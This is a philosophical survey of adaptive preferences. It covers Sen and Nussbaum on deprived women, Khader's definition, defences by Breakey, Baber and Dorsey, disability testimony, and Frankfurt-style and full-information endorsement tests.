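A woman who thinks only of her family's welfare will tend to get less food, medical care and schooling. Less schooling weakens her position the next time the family divides its resources, and her daughters may inherit the same disadvantage. Sen writes that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived." As evidence he points to Punjab and Haryana, where few women earned money outside the home and there were only 87 or 88 women for every 100 men. Kerala, in the south, where women had a larger role in outside work, had 103. The comparison fits his account,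 but it cannot separate the effect of women's view of their own interests from the effect of their earnings.

The philosophers Ann Cudd and Anita Superson write about "deformed desires", which arise from oppressive conditions and help keep the people who have them oppressed. Cudd's essay *Oppression by Choice* (1994) shows that choices can help sustain oppression even when the desires behind them are ordinary. Suppose a couple with equal talents has a child, and one parent has to give up paid work. Because women generally earn less, the family loses less money if the mother stays home. But when many families make this choice, employers come to expect that women will leave and so pay and promote them less, which gives the next couple the same financial reason for the mother to stay home.

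The mother's desire to stay home is deformed if growing up under this arrangement has made her want it for its own sake. She would then stay home even if she earned more than her husband, though in a fairer society she would have preferred to keep her job. Her husband benefits, and so do other men who compete for the jobs that women leave. The desire also conflicts with her interest in her own welfare. She may still want her own money and some security if the marriage ends, and staying home frustrates those desires. If she no longer wants these things, she feels no conflict, but she still needs them.

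Richard Brandt, whose theory Nussbaum discusses, counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person reflects repeatedly on the facts without pressure or evaluative language. He expected this to remove prejudices that people had merely absorbed from their culture, such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum replies that people also learn their hatred of cruelty and love of free speech from their culture, so the therapy might remove those too. She suspects that Brandt reached conclusions he liked by relying on unstated liberal values.

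Superson, in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), argues that informed desire tests do not exclude deformed desires. A mother could know all about women's wages and the finances of divorce and still want to stay home. Superson therefore adds a requirement, inspired by Kant, that the person appreciate her own equal worth. If she does, the features that make a desire deformed also make it irrational for her to adopt. A woman who thinks her own plans matter as much as her husband's has no reason to give way to him every time, though she might well give up a year's work to nurse him through an illness.

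Superson builds into the test a value judgment that Brandt tried to avoid. A welfarist who asks only what people want will object that a woman who doubts her equal worth may be mistaken without being irrational. To answer this objection, Superson needs to show that failing to see one's own worth is irrational.

### Khader's definition

Superson and Natalie Stoljar conclude that women who act on such desires are not autonomous. Serene Khader thinks this is the wrong diagnosis. If development workers believe that poor women's preferences are not really their own, they have a ready excuse for ignoring what the women say. In her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she defines adaptive preferences by their relation to well-being. On her narrower use of the term, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

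1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
3. She would probably not have formed it under better conditions, or might give it up if she experienced them and thought critically about it.

Khader keeps "basic flourishing" vague on purpose. She expects people from different cultures to agree more about the basics, such as adequate food, than about the best kind of life.

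The runner who turned against running does not have an adaptive preference in this sense, because a person can flourish as a swimmer. A rich man who ruins his health with drink may fail the second condition, since he had every advantage. A poor woman who fasts for religious reasons fails the third if she would fast just as strictly in comfort. The girl who never wished to read meets all three conditions if she would have wanted to learn had there been a school for girls in her village.

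Khader does not require an adaptive preference to be irrational or unconscious, or the person to have downgraded anything she once liked. Her definition can therefore include someone who deliberately rids herself of desires because her options have become so poor. Elster cannot easily criticize this case, because he approves of character planning. On Khader's definition, the simple tastes of Bovens's underpaid worker may be adaptive if they leave him hungry, but not if he merely goes without holidays.

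The two versions of the third condition come from different passages of the book, and a preference can meet one but not the other. A woman of seventy might have formed quite different preferences if she had grown up in better conditions, yet be too settled to change them now. Her preferences are adaptive on the first version but perhaps not on the second. The second is easier to check, because others can improve her conditions, talk to her and see whether her preferences change, but they can't observe what she would have preferred after a different childhood.

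Khader bases this condition on the assumption that people generally want to flourish. If they do, then when someone in bad circumstances prefers something that harms her, the circumstances are a likely cause. But this is only a presumption, and her own account may defeat it.

### Distorted values and forced trade-offs

Khader argues that people with adaptive preferences often remain autonomous, partly because deprivation rarely affects everything they care about. In what she calls selective value distortion, a person undervalues some part of her own flourishing while valuing other parts properly. A woman might work hard to keep her children healthy and speak up in village meetings, and still believe that women need less food than men. Nussbaum's examples fit this pattern. Jayamma, for instance, accepted unequal pay but fiercely defended her bodily integrity, so it would be a mistake to treat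 her as having no judgment of her own.

Other cases involve no distortion. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realizes that the girl will survive only if she marries a man with money. The mother need not think that early marriage is good or that her daughter's freedom is unimportant. She gives up one part of the girl's flourishing to protect another. Khader counts such forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences, but the thesis argues that they are not.

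The thesis is more convincing here if the term is supposed to describe a change in what someone cares about. The mother would presumably refuse the marriage as soon as she had enough food, so her ranking of the two lives has not changed. Khader's wider category is still useful because it identifies people whose choices an aid agency should re-examine before treating them as endorsements. But the remedies differ. Food would solve the mother's problem, while the woman who believes that women need less might give any extra food to her sons.

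According to Robeyns, Khader warns of three mistakes that outsiders make here, which Khader calls occupational hazards. One is to look for a psychological explanation when the obstacle is practical. A woman who never visits the clinic may care a great deal about her health but have no bus to get there. Another is to misread a trade-off, such as by assuming that a woman who stays with a violent husband does not value her safety, when she is staying to keep her children housed. The third is to fail to recognize a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture or class. Finding out which of these explanations applies might take an anthropologist months, which is longer than a visiting official may have.

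### Paternalism and deliberation

Critics ask what entitles feminists and development workers to tell other women what to want. Nussbaum first replies that governments should guarantee capabilities and leave people free not to use them. A woman with a right to equal pay, for example, can still choose to stay home. Nussbaum also argues that deferring to existing preferences is less democratic than it looks, because intimidation and tradition can weaken people's desire for liberty itself. Laws shape preferences too, so an official who keeps the present laws because people have got used to them is not being neutral.

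These replies work better for constitutions than for someone who has to decide what to do in a particular village. Khader's deliberative perfectionism is meant for that situation. A practitioner who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences first talks with its members to try to learn how the preferences affect their flourishing. The suspicion may turn out to be wrong. If there are good reasons to keep it, she and the people concerned discuss the preferences and look for a way to change things. Robeyns compares this with Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township, which also relied on discussion with the participants.

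This answers the objection that outsiders impose their own idea of a good life without listening, but it does not make the two sides equal. The practitioner usually chooses the topic, and she may control money that the village needs, so people have a reason to agree with her. Nussbaum remarks that women often say one thing in the presence of oppression and another to people they trust, so discussion will reveal little until that trust exists. Statisticians working with a national survey cannot hold discussions at all. They can check whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did, but they cannot tell from this which individuals have adapted.

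A person's later approval of a change does not prove that it was good for her either. The women of Andhra Pradesh approve of the changes in their lives, but a woman who has adapted to a subordinate role may approve of her role just as sincerely. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that she may even be right about what is now good for her. If an experience has transformed what she cares about, the life she has adapted to may now suit her better than the alternatives. Even so, a different transformation might have been better for her in the first place. A practitioner who meets her late in life therefore has less reason to try to change her preferences than to make sure that younger women have other options.

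## Defences of adaptive preferences

Khader's definition does not fault the injured runner. A critic who looked only at where preferences come from would have to fault her, and would have trouble excusing almost anyone. Philosophers call this the overgeneralization problem. As an argument, it runs:

1. If a person prefers one thing to another because of what was available to her, her preference has no authority.
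2. Nearly everyone's preferences depend on what was available to them.
3. So hardly any preferences have authority.

Few people can accept the conclusion, and the second premise is hard to deny. A poet who grew up in Lisbon would rather write in Portuguese than in Finnish, even if she could become fluent in Finnish overnight. If she had grown up in Helsinki, she would prefer Finnish. A boy who dreamed of playing football for his country trains as a physiotherapist instead, and by thirty he would not swap careers. A man adores his wife, whom he met because a university put them at the same laboratory bench. At another bench he might have met and loved someone else just as much, but realizing this gives him no reason to trust his love less. So the first premise must be false, and adaptation alone cannot make a preference defective.

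A critic can reply that these cases differ. The poet and the husband love what they came to know, and availability only determined what they came to know. The physiotherapist stopped wanting something he could not have. Elster's definition requires frustration, so it does not apply to the poet or the husband. But if the physiotherapist's ambitions shifted without planning, because the old ones had become painful, Elster has to call his new preference adaptive, even though most people would see the change as part of growing up. Narrowing the criterion therefore reduces the number of sensible preferences wrongly classed as defective, without eliminating them.

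### Giving up hopeless desires

Bruckner defends preferences like the physiotherapist's. He thinks the person's own appraisal separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones. An adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it on examining it, even if she never does. It need not have begun autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would do her real harm, despite her parents' motives.

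This answers Elster, who objects to a preference because of the process that produced it, but not Superson, who worries about women who would endorse their subordinate role on reflection because they doubt their own worth.

Breakey's own defence begins by separating several things that can happen to a person who cannot get what she wants:

- She comes to believe that her desire is morally wrong, so she still has it but refuses to act on it.
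- She becomes resigned. She still wants the thing, but has learned that nothing she does will help, or that her wants do not matter.
- She stops wanting it, because wanting it was making her unhappy.
- She decides that it was never worth having.
- She works up a disgust for it and dwells on its defects, while the desire survives underneath.

Breakey defends adaptation only when a person stops wanting something because wanting it made them unhappy. He calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought that happiness depends heavily on having desires one can fulfil. A hopeless desire brings disappointment and anxiety, wanting can itself be unpleasant, and pursuing the desire takes time and effort that could go to other things. The desire also gives whoever controls the desired thing power over the person who wants it. Epictetus, a Stoic, concluded that anyone who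 wants to be free should want nothing that depends on other people.

Elster already accepts deliberate Stoic training, but Breakey objects that Elster distinguishes it too sharply from other ways of adapting. Someone who burns an old lover's photographs, or tells himself to grow up, is also shaping his own desires to some extent. Breakey also accepts changes that happen almost without the person noticing. The runner who says "I've gone off running" and believes nothing false about it would therefore be adapting in a respectable way. Breakey accepts this conclusion mainly because she is happier, but Elster would reject it.

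Breakey argues that most of Sen and Nussbaum's examples show resignation rather than adapted preferences. In one example, Vasanti hated her husband's violence but put up with it, so her preferences had not adapted to it. On his view, reformers should challenge her belief that nothing can change, or that a wife's suffering doesn't count, and they can do this without calling her preferences defective. He adds that people seem unable to adapt to widespread powerlessness as they do to other hardships, and become resigned instead. He takes this as a hint that people need some control over their lives, whatever their preferences become.

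Some changes of preference cause political problems, and Breakey responds by limiting what such preferences can justify. A woman living under illiberal laws may reasonably come to prefer life at home to a job she could never get. If she concludes that paid work is wrong for all women, including her daughters, she makes the fox's mistake about the grapes, judging a thing's value by whether she can get it. Her preference gives others a reason to respect her choices about her own life, but no reason to offer fewer jobs to other women.

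That protects the daughters better than the mother. Bovens's underpaid worker, who copes by developing simple tastes, may have judged his prospects accurately and be happier for it. His simple tastes are no reason to underpay the next worker, but Breakey says less about what they imply for his own wages. A similar difficulty arises in a passage Breakey quotes from Epictetus, who says that men flatter girls from the age of fourteen. Seeing that men value them only for pleasure, the girls adorn themselves and put all their hopes in doing so. Breakey thinks such preferences fail Bruckner's test if the girls overlook other ways to be happy, or the risks of this one. But suppose a girl has overlooked nothing, and pleasing men really is her only route to a comfortable life. Her preference then passes the test, and anything wrong must lie in her circumstances.

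### People who wanted better all along

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, agrees that the standard examples contain little adaptation, but for a different reason. She thinks critics of utilitarianism confuse preferences with cravings. For Baber, to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it after deliberation and with the relevant information. So a student who picks Spanish might prefer Sanskrit without ever having heard of it. Baber is on a diet and no longer craves cheese, but she still prefers it to tofu because she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight.

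On this account, Jayamma, the brick worker, would most like a better job, but she believes, with good reason, that she can't have one. She would rather do her present job without feeling outraged about it than with the outrage, so she avoids the outrage. Vasanti most wanted a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with beatings to no home at all. She thought her family would not take her back, and when they did, she left her husband.

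If Baber is right, Nussbaum's main objection to judging welfare by preferences fails. Jayamma prefers higher pay, so a utilitarian has a reason to raise it even though she never complains. Baber's account also explains why improving people's lives is usually better than getting them used to bad ones. Losing the craving for cheese spares Baber some frustration, but a convincing low-calorie Stilton would spare her the frustration and give her the cheese as well.

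Baber accepts that preferences sometimes really change, as when hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery grew attached to their captors and one begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with them. The women of Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, demanded clean water once they thought they could get it. Baber infers that they had preferred it all along and had lacked only information.

Baber's inference is weakened by the fact that Elster's own test for adaptation is whether a preference reverses when the option becomes available. If the fox jumps for the grapes once he can reach them, Elster concludes that the fox's preference had adapted, while Baber concludes that he preferred the grapes all along. They agree about what the fox does but disagree about which of his states to call a preference. Baber's usage helps utilitarians only if they aim to give people what they would choose with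 better information.

Finding out what people would choose with more information is also difficult. Baber cites surveys on whether a husband is ever justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria, 44 per cent of women said yes in 2003 and 21 per cent in 2013. In Benin, the figure fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. She suggests that many women had been reporting what the local code allows, and that they then learned through education that other codes exist. This may be right, since secondary schooling and household wealth were among the best predictors of rejecting wife-beating, while paid work was not. But schooling can also change what people value, and we cannot tell from the figures how much of the fall came from changed values and how much from learning about alternatives.

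Baber's account leaves two groups of critics unsatisfied. Some women, fully informed and with enough food in the house, may still prefer to feed their sons first. Baber thinks such cases are rare, but the view she defends gives no grounds for complaint on the woman's behalf. She also rejects Elster's concern about autonomy, holding that autonomy has value only as a means to satisfying preferences. She even suggests that self-deception may be a better policy than character planning, because it takes less work.

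### Whether adaptation explains anything

The Lisbon poet shows that preferences can depend on what was available without being suspect. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, makes a more general case. Preferences ordinarily count in morality, in judging what is good for a person and in political justice, but philosophers often treat adaptive preferences as exceptions and revise their theories to accommodate them. Dorsey argues that if the usual examples are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

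Two women might both prefer to eat last and least because they think women's hunger matters less than men's. One grew up in a family that never had enough food, and came to want little because there was little. The other grew up with plenty of food and got the idea from a preacher she admired. Only the first woman's preference is adaptive. But both women go hungry and undervalue themselves, so it would be strange to find fault with one preference and not the other. If something is wrong with the first woman's preference, it doesn't seem to be that scarcity caused it.

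A defender of Elster could answer that preferences can go wrong in more than one way. Frustration may have distorted the first woman's preferences, while the preacher manipulated the second woman. This reply is unavailable if we stipulate that the preacher was honest and the second woman thought the matter over. If her preference still looks bad, the objection must be to what she prefers or to how she sees herself. Most people would probably think it does still look bad, which supports Dorsey.

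Dorsey's conclusion is a bigger problem for Elster than for Khader. Scarcity matters in Khader's definition, but a preference must also conflict with the person's basic flourishing, and this conflict gives an aid worker a reason to be concerned. Even if Dorsey is right, the preference's history can still help the aid worker decide where to look for a problem, without being the problem itself. If a village has never had a school, the villagers' lack of interest in schooling is poor evidence that it would do them no good.

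Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, thinks part of the trouble is that the label covers two failings. Some adaptive preferences are a bad guide to the person's interests, and others are a bad guide to just policy. Begon regards both kinds as nonautonomous but only the first as irrational. A government could therefore decline to base its policy on someone's modest expectations, perhaps Jayamma's, without suggesting that her reasoning is faulty.

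### Disability

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be rid of their disability. Others often attribute these views to adaptation, which the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks is usually unjustified. Her *Precis of The Minority Body* defends what she calls a mere-difference view, on which physical disability does not by itself make a person's life better or worse. On this view, disability can still make some people's lives worse, and it can have drawbacks that would remain in a much fairer society.

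In *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) reports Barnes's argument against dismissing a deaf woman's contentment as an adaptive preference. On Nussbaum's conception, a preference is adaptive in the objectionable sense only if it leads the person away from something good, so anyone who applies the label to the woman's contentment must already assume that deafness is bad for her. Barnes replies that this is "precisely what's up for debate", so the diagnosis begs the question. Critics might instead rely only on the fact that people's minds adjust to their circumstances, but the same reasoning could then dismiss a gay man who says he is happy being gay, or a woman who says she is happy being a woman.

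Marsh doubts that this settles the matter. A skeptic can say that there is something bad about being blind but not about being gay, and so explain away only the blind person's testimony. Marsh thinks someone might reasonably hold this view in private, though it would not persuade anyone who disagrees. But the skeptic then needs grounds other than adaptation for believing that blindness is bad, because adaptation could explain why a blind person is mistaken about her life only after someone has shown that she is mistaken.

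People once found it obvious that being gay or female made a life worse. Barnes also argues that because they were wrong, we should distrust similar intuitions about disability. Marsh points out that this argument can overgeneralize too. Hermits who don't want human company are also a minority, and they might say that others have always misjudged people like them. Many who trust disabled people's testimony would hesitate to trust the hermits', and it is hard to justify this difference with an argument that a hermit would have to accept.

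The strength of a person's evidence also depends on what she is reporting. A woman deaf from birth has excellent evidence about whether she is happy and whether she values being deaf, but less about whether she would have been happier hearing, because she has never heard. Hearing people who feel sure they would be miserable if deaf are in the same position. Nobody's own experience can establish how disabled people fare in general.

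Marsh finds the testimony and the data mixed. The disability rights activist Harriet McBryde Johnson wrote that disabled people are not worse off "in any meaningful sense." Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes bones break easily, says that she does not hate her life but does hate her disability. In a 2011 study that Marsh cites, Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. The study's subtitle is "Happy Majority, Miserable Minority", yet 58 per cent of the patients said they did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Someone can be content with her life and still not want emergency treatment to prolong it, so the results depend heavily on which question patients are asked.

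Richard Lucas's 2007 study bears more directly on adaptation because it used two nationally representative surveys that followed the same people over time. Lucas found that long-term disability was associated with lasting changes in how people rated their well-being. Marsh cites the study as evidence that people who become disabled later in life are quite often less satisfied even after they have adapted. The drop could be due to lost income or other people's behaviour rather than pain or lost abilities, so it does not refute the mere-difference view. But it is evidence against the idea that disabled people will report contentment whatever happens to them. If their ratings can fall and stay down, a high rating is better evidence that a life is going well.

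Skeptics also have to explain why they trust non-disabled people's judgments of their own lives. Marsh suggests that roughly 80 per cent of people have an optimism bias, and non-disabled people also get used to disappointments and illnesses. A skeptic who thinks adaptation makes disabled people's judgments worthless should therefore doubt her own contentment. Marsh adds that wrongly dismissing what people say about their own lives can hurt and insult them, which is a moral reason for caution.

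Barnes limits her view to physical disability. In *Replies to Commentaries* (2020), she says that a similar view about inequalities in health "would be a disaster", because poor health is plainly not as good as vibrant health. Evidence about painful, worsening disease therefore does not straightforwardly refute her view. But she accepts that some disabilities consist partly of health problems, and in those cases it may be hard to tell whether a patient is complaining about the disability or the health problem.

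This defence does not require Sen to trust the Singur widows' reports that they were well, since he can point directly to hunger and untreated illness. Barnes likewise allows people to discount testimony when they have independent reason to think it unreliable, as with hostages who come to prefer captivity. Her argument is a problem for anyone whose only evidence that a life is bad is that the person living it has got used to it.

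### Good now, but worse in prospect

Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the time from which one judges it. Most of these disputes assume that it must be one or the other. A girl of twelve, for example, might either stay at school or leave to keep house for her brothers. Either life would transform her. At school she would come to care about books and argument, whereas at home she would come to care about running a household well, and at forty would find the idea of studying faintly ridiculous.

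Suppose a twelve-year-old girl can stay at school or leave for a life in the household. If she stays, she will become someone for whom a life of study scores 90. If she leaves, she will become someone for whom the household scores 70. Staying is therefore better for her at twelve. But if she leaves, a life of study might score only 30 for her at forty, because she no longer cares about what it offers. Her preference for the household is now good for her, although acquiring it was the worse of the two possible changes. Comparing 90 with 70 means comparing lives that she would judge by different standards, which is harder for some theories of well-being than for others.

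Terlazzo claims that both judgments hold on all the most widely defended theories of welfare. This is clearest if welfare consists in getting what one wants, since the woman at forty wants the household. It is less obvious if some goods benefit everyone, because learning would then seem to be good for her at any age. A defender could say that a good benefits someone less if she can no longer enjoy it or take an interest in it. But this reply is less convincing for food and safety than for books, because a woman who has stopped minding hunger is still undernourished.

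Where it works, Terlazzo's argument explains how Nussbaum can be right that the girl lost something and Baber can be right that the woman would also lose something if a reformer took her household away. The woman's gladness about how her life turned out supports only the second claim. Similarly, a hearing man could have good reason to avoid going deaf, because the transition would be painful and he would lose things he now loves. Years after losing his hearing, he might have equally good reason to turn down an operation to restore it, and neither choice would show that the other was mistaken.

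## Endorsement on reflection as a test

Bruckner excuses the physiotherapist's new ambitions because the physiotherapist would approve of them if he examined them. Many philosophers use the same idea to decide which preferences are a person's own. Its best-known source is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than adaptation, but he wanted to explain how someone can have a desire that is not truly his.

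### Three addicts

Frankfurt's explanation relies on second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to determine what one does. Someone has a second-order volition if she wants to act on her desire to work rather than on her laziness. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, but not want it to make him take the drug. His is a second-order desire but not a volition. Frankfurt thinks a creature without any second-order volitions is not a person.

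Frankfurt then compares three addicts who all give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to prevail. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but always fails. By siding with the desire to stay off the drug, he makes it "more truly his own", in Frankfurt's phrase, so he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton may have the same two desires, and may be clever about finding his next dose, but he does not care which desire prevails. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

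The willing addict could not stop if he tried, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him. He still lacks free will in the full sense. Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

On this account, it hardly matters where the desire came from. Frankfurt imagines that someone else deliberately addicted the willing addict, and thinks both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. The sour runner who says her knee put her off running and that she doesn't mind would also pass, provided she is content to act on her new taste. The test therefore appeals to anyone worried about overgeneralization, because much ordinary adaptation passes it without any inquiry into the past.

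Gerald Dworkin used the idea to define autonomy. In the 1988 version that Colburn quotes, autonomy is "a second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences" and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Because autonomy is a capacity, a person can have it without examining most of what she wants.

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) holds that the process of identifying with one's motives must meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out the two resulting conditions. "Authenticity" requires a person to identify with her desires and values after critical reflection. "Procedural independence" requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to her. The second condition depends partly on how she came to identify with her desires and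 values, a history that Frankfurt leaves out.

### What gives the higher desire its standing

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are simply more desires. The unwilling addict has two conflicting desires, and he supposedly sides with one by having a third. But he might not care about the third, which would make him a wanton about his second-order desires. If only a fourth desire can make the third his own, the fourth will need a fifth, and so on.

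Frankfurt anticipates the problem and answers that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If someone asks a man who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work whether he wants to want this, he can reply that the question does not arise. Watson finds this answer either arbitrary or beside the point. If being decisive only means refusing to go up another level, the refusal gives the second-order desire no special standing. If the commitment itself matters, it could just as well be to a course of action rather than to a desire, and the hierarchy is unnecessary.

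In a later essay, discussed in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, Frankfurt compares the decision with checking a sum. It is not arbitrary for someone to stop after adding up a column twice if she is confident that a third attempt would give the same total. But a sum has a correct total whether or not anyone is confident about it. It is less clear what a person's confidence could be right or wrong about when she reviews her own desires.

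Frankfurt also appealed to satisfaction, meaning that a person has no inclination to change how her desires are arranged. This stops the regress, because lacking an inclination is not a further desire. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's proposals stop the regress but argues that identification is too strong a criterion of personhood and satisfaction too weak. The weakness of satisfaction matters for deprived people. A woman whose family has overruled her all her life may have no inclination to change what she wants simply because she has stopped expecting the change to make a difference.

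Watson distinguishes desires by their source instead of their level. He gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in hitting him, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. She acts freely when her values determine what she does.

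On the view Watson associates with David Hume, reason takes utilities as given and calculates expected utility from them. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also assigns the utilities, by judging what is worth having. Watson thinks people usually ask first which course of action is best, and only then form wishes about which of their desires should win. The addict wants his desire to abstain to win because he thinks abstaining is better, so he doesn't need an endless series of further desires to support that wish.

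Values can still have the same sources as desires. Watson describes someone whose upbringing has left her with an aversion to divorce, although she sees no justification for staying married. He says the aversion is not one of her values. But suppose she also learned arguments against divorce from her upbringing, and she sincerely accepts them. Then the aversion does reflect her values, and his account gives her no reason to distrust it.

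Watson later conceded that valuing something is not the same as judging it good, a point the MIT OpenCourseWare notes also discuss. People sometimes commit fully to things they don't think are best, without feeling alienated from themselves. If so, a value judgment can be as alien to a person as a craving, and Watson has to explain what makes some judgments the person's own.

### The wife and the dishes

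Marilyn Friedman objects that the higher-order desire may be the wrong one to trust. Her example is the wife whom Colburn uses against Elster. The wife wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants to have only obedient desires, because her upbringing has taught her an oppressive ideal of obedience to her husband. If autonomy requires people to bring their first-order desires into line with their higher-order ones, she should try to get rid of her reluctance. Most people would think she'd be more autonomous if she left the dishes in the sink and reconsidered the ideal of obedience.

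The example is awkward for Frankfurt because the wife closely resembles the unwilling addict. Each has a desire to do something and a higher-order wish that this desire would not prevail. We side with the addict's higher-order wish and against the wife's, so the arrangement of their desires cannot explain why we judge the two cases differently.

A defender could say that the wife is not wholehearted, because part of her resists. But the addict's craving also resists his wish to be clean, and nobody thinks that counts against the wish. Watson would ask what she values. If she calmly judges that a good wife obeys, her reluctance to wash up is a mere desire, and his account supports obedience as firmly as Frankfurt's. If she has never really believed this and only feels guilty when she disobeys, her guilt resembles the aversion to divorce, and Watson can side with her reluctance.

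A better reply for Dworkin is that her upbringing deprived her ideal of procedural independence. Yet almost everyone gets their first ideals from their parents, including the ideal of thinking for oneself, so Dworkin needs to say which kinds of upbringing make an ideal alien. He cannot settle this by asking whether she endorses her upbringing, because the condition was supposed to check her endorsement.

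The wife fails the endorsement test only because her upbringing did not go far enough to make her enjoy washing up. If it had, her desires would agree at every level. Martin (2024) describes the political side of this worry, which is that women's willing participation may seem to protect sexist practices from criticism if they endorse the desires that gendered socialization has given them.

### What a fully informed self would want

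People often endorse bad preferences because they are ignorant or confused, so a natural way to repair the test is to ask what someone would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is one version. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose his aversion if he thought repeatedly about how gentle most dogs are.

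Peter Railton's version has become a standard target for critics. As quoted in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), Railton holds that a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. Railton uses the double "want" so that the informed self serves as an adviser rather than a model to imitate. The LessWrong writer crazy88 gives the example of someone who hopes to see a film and so should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of him would have no desire to look it up, because he would already know, but he would want his ignorant self to do so.

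Information has some claim to authority because people already worry about lacking it. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes Railton as saying that someone who doubts whether what he desires is really good for him typically feels that he knows too little about it, himself or the world, or that he is not thinking about it properly. The adviser has the knowledge this person feels he lacks and thinks about the matter properly.

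Connie Rosati objects that becoming fully informed may change a person too much. In a review of her argument, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a tactless woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser is a fully informed version of herself, who must feel empathy, which the woman lacks, to understand fully how this hurts them. The adviser wants her to stop, but the woman does not share that concern. She may be no more moved than a person who hates chocolate would be to learn that an imaginary version of her who loves it recommends the chocolate pie. In words Shemmer quotes from Rosati, the woman may protest that the informed person is "not really her."

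The objection assumes that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she could care about. Someone who thinks tact is good for the woman whether or not she could care about it will not be persuaded by her protest. Rosati also qualifies the objection. She grants that the informed standpoint can have authority over us as long as it bears on the concerns that led us to seek it. If the woman wondered why her friends keep leaving, the adviser's answer would be relevant to her even though she lacks the adviser's feelings. It is harder to say why the advice would have authority over her if she never wondered.

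*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis, replies to Rosati that a person's motives include her ideals as well as her current habits and feelings. A tactless woman who would like to be kinder has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser. This reply works for people who already want to change in the direction the adviser recommends, but not for people whose ideals would change as they became fully informed. Shemmer imagines a man whose informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. The informed self wants him to convert too. The man has made no mistake about the facts, and it is hard to see why he should defer to his informed self.

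Rosati's second argument is that no such adviser could exist. According to Norlin, she considers a choice between a life of close attention to other people and one of stubborn insensitivity. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of character, and an adviser who could appreciate both might have no stable character from which to prefer one. David Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. crazy88 reports Sobel's objections that remembering a life from a very different point of view may not resemble living it, and that the procedure might drive the adviser mad. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He suggests asking what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, because that adviser would be much closer to the person she advises.

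A closer adviser still needs some basis for her advice. Shemmer observes that a wine expert might want expensive bottles for himself but not for his untrained self, who would get too little pleasure from them to justify the price. That is sensible, but it already relies on a view about what makes the untrained self better off. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent has the same drawback, because benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the account was supposed to explain.

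### When the standard changes too

All these tests compare a preference with something else in the person's mind, such as a higher-order wish, a value or an informed judgment. If an experience changes both, the preference can pass no matter how the change happened. Suppose Helen, a schoolteacher, joins a trading firm to pay off a debt.

1. Before she starts, she would rather be home by six than work late for a bonus. She judges a life mainly by its friendships, and by this standard she approves of her preference.
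2. After a year she finds the work thrilling and would rather stay late than see her friends. She still judges a life by its friendships, so she disapproves. She wishes the office had less of a pull on her, and her new preference fails the test.
3. Over the next two years she spends nearly all her time with ambitious people. Her friends stop calling, and feeling guilty about them is unpleasant. She gradually comes to judge a life by what a person achieves, and her old evenings begin to look idle.
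4. She thinks it over again. She still prefers to stay late, and by her new standard she approves without reservation. The preference passes.

Helen's preference for staying late was the same after one year and after three. It failed the test the first time and passed the second because the firm had meanwhile changed the standard she judged it by. Her approval shows that her desires and values now agree, but it is poor evidence that the change was good, since the same surroundings produced both the preference and the approval.

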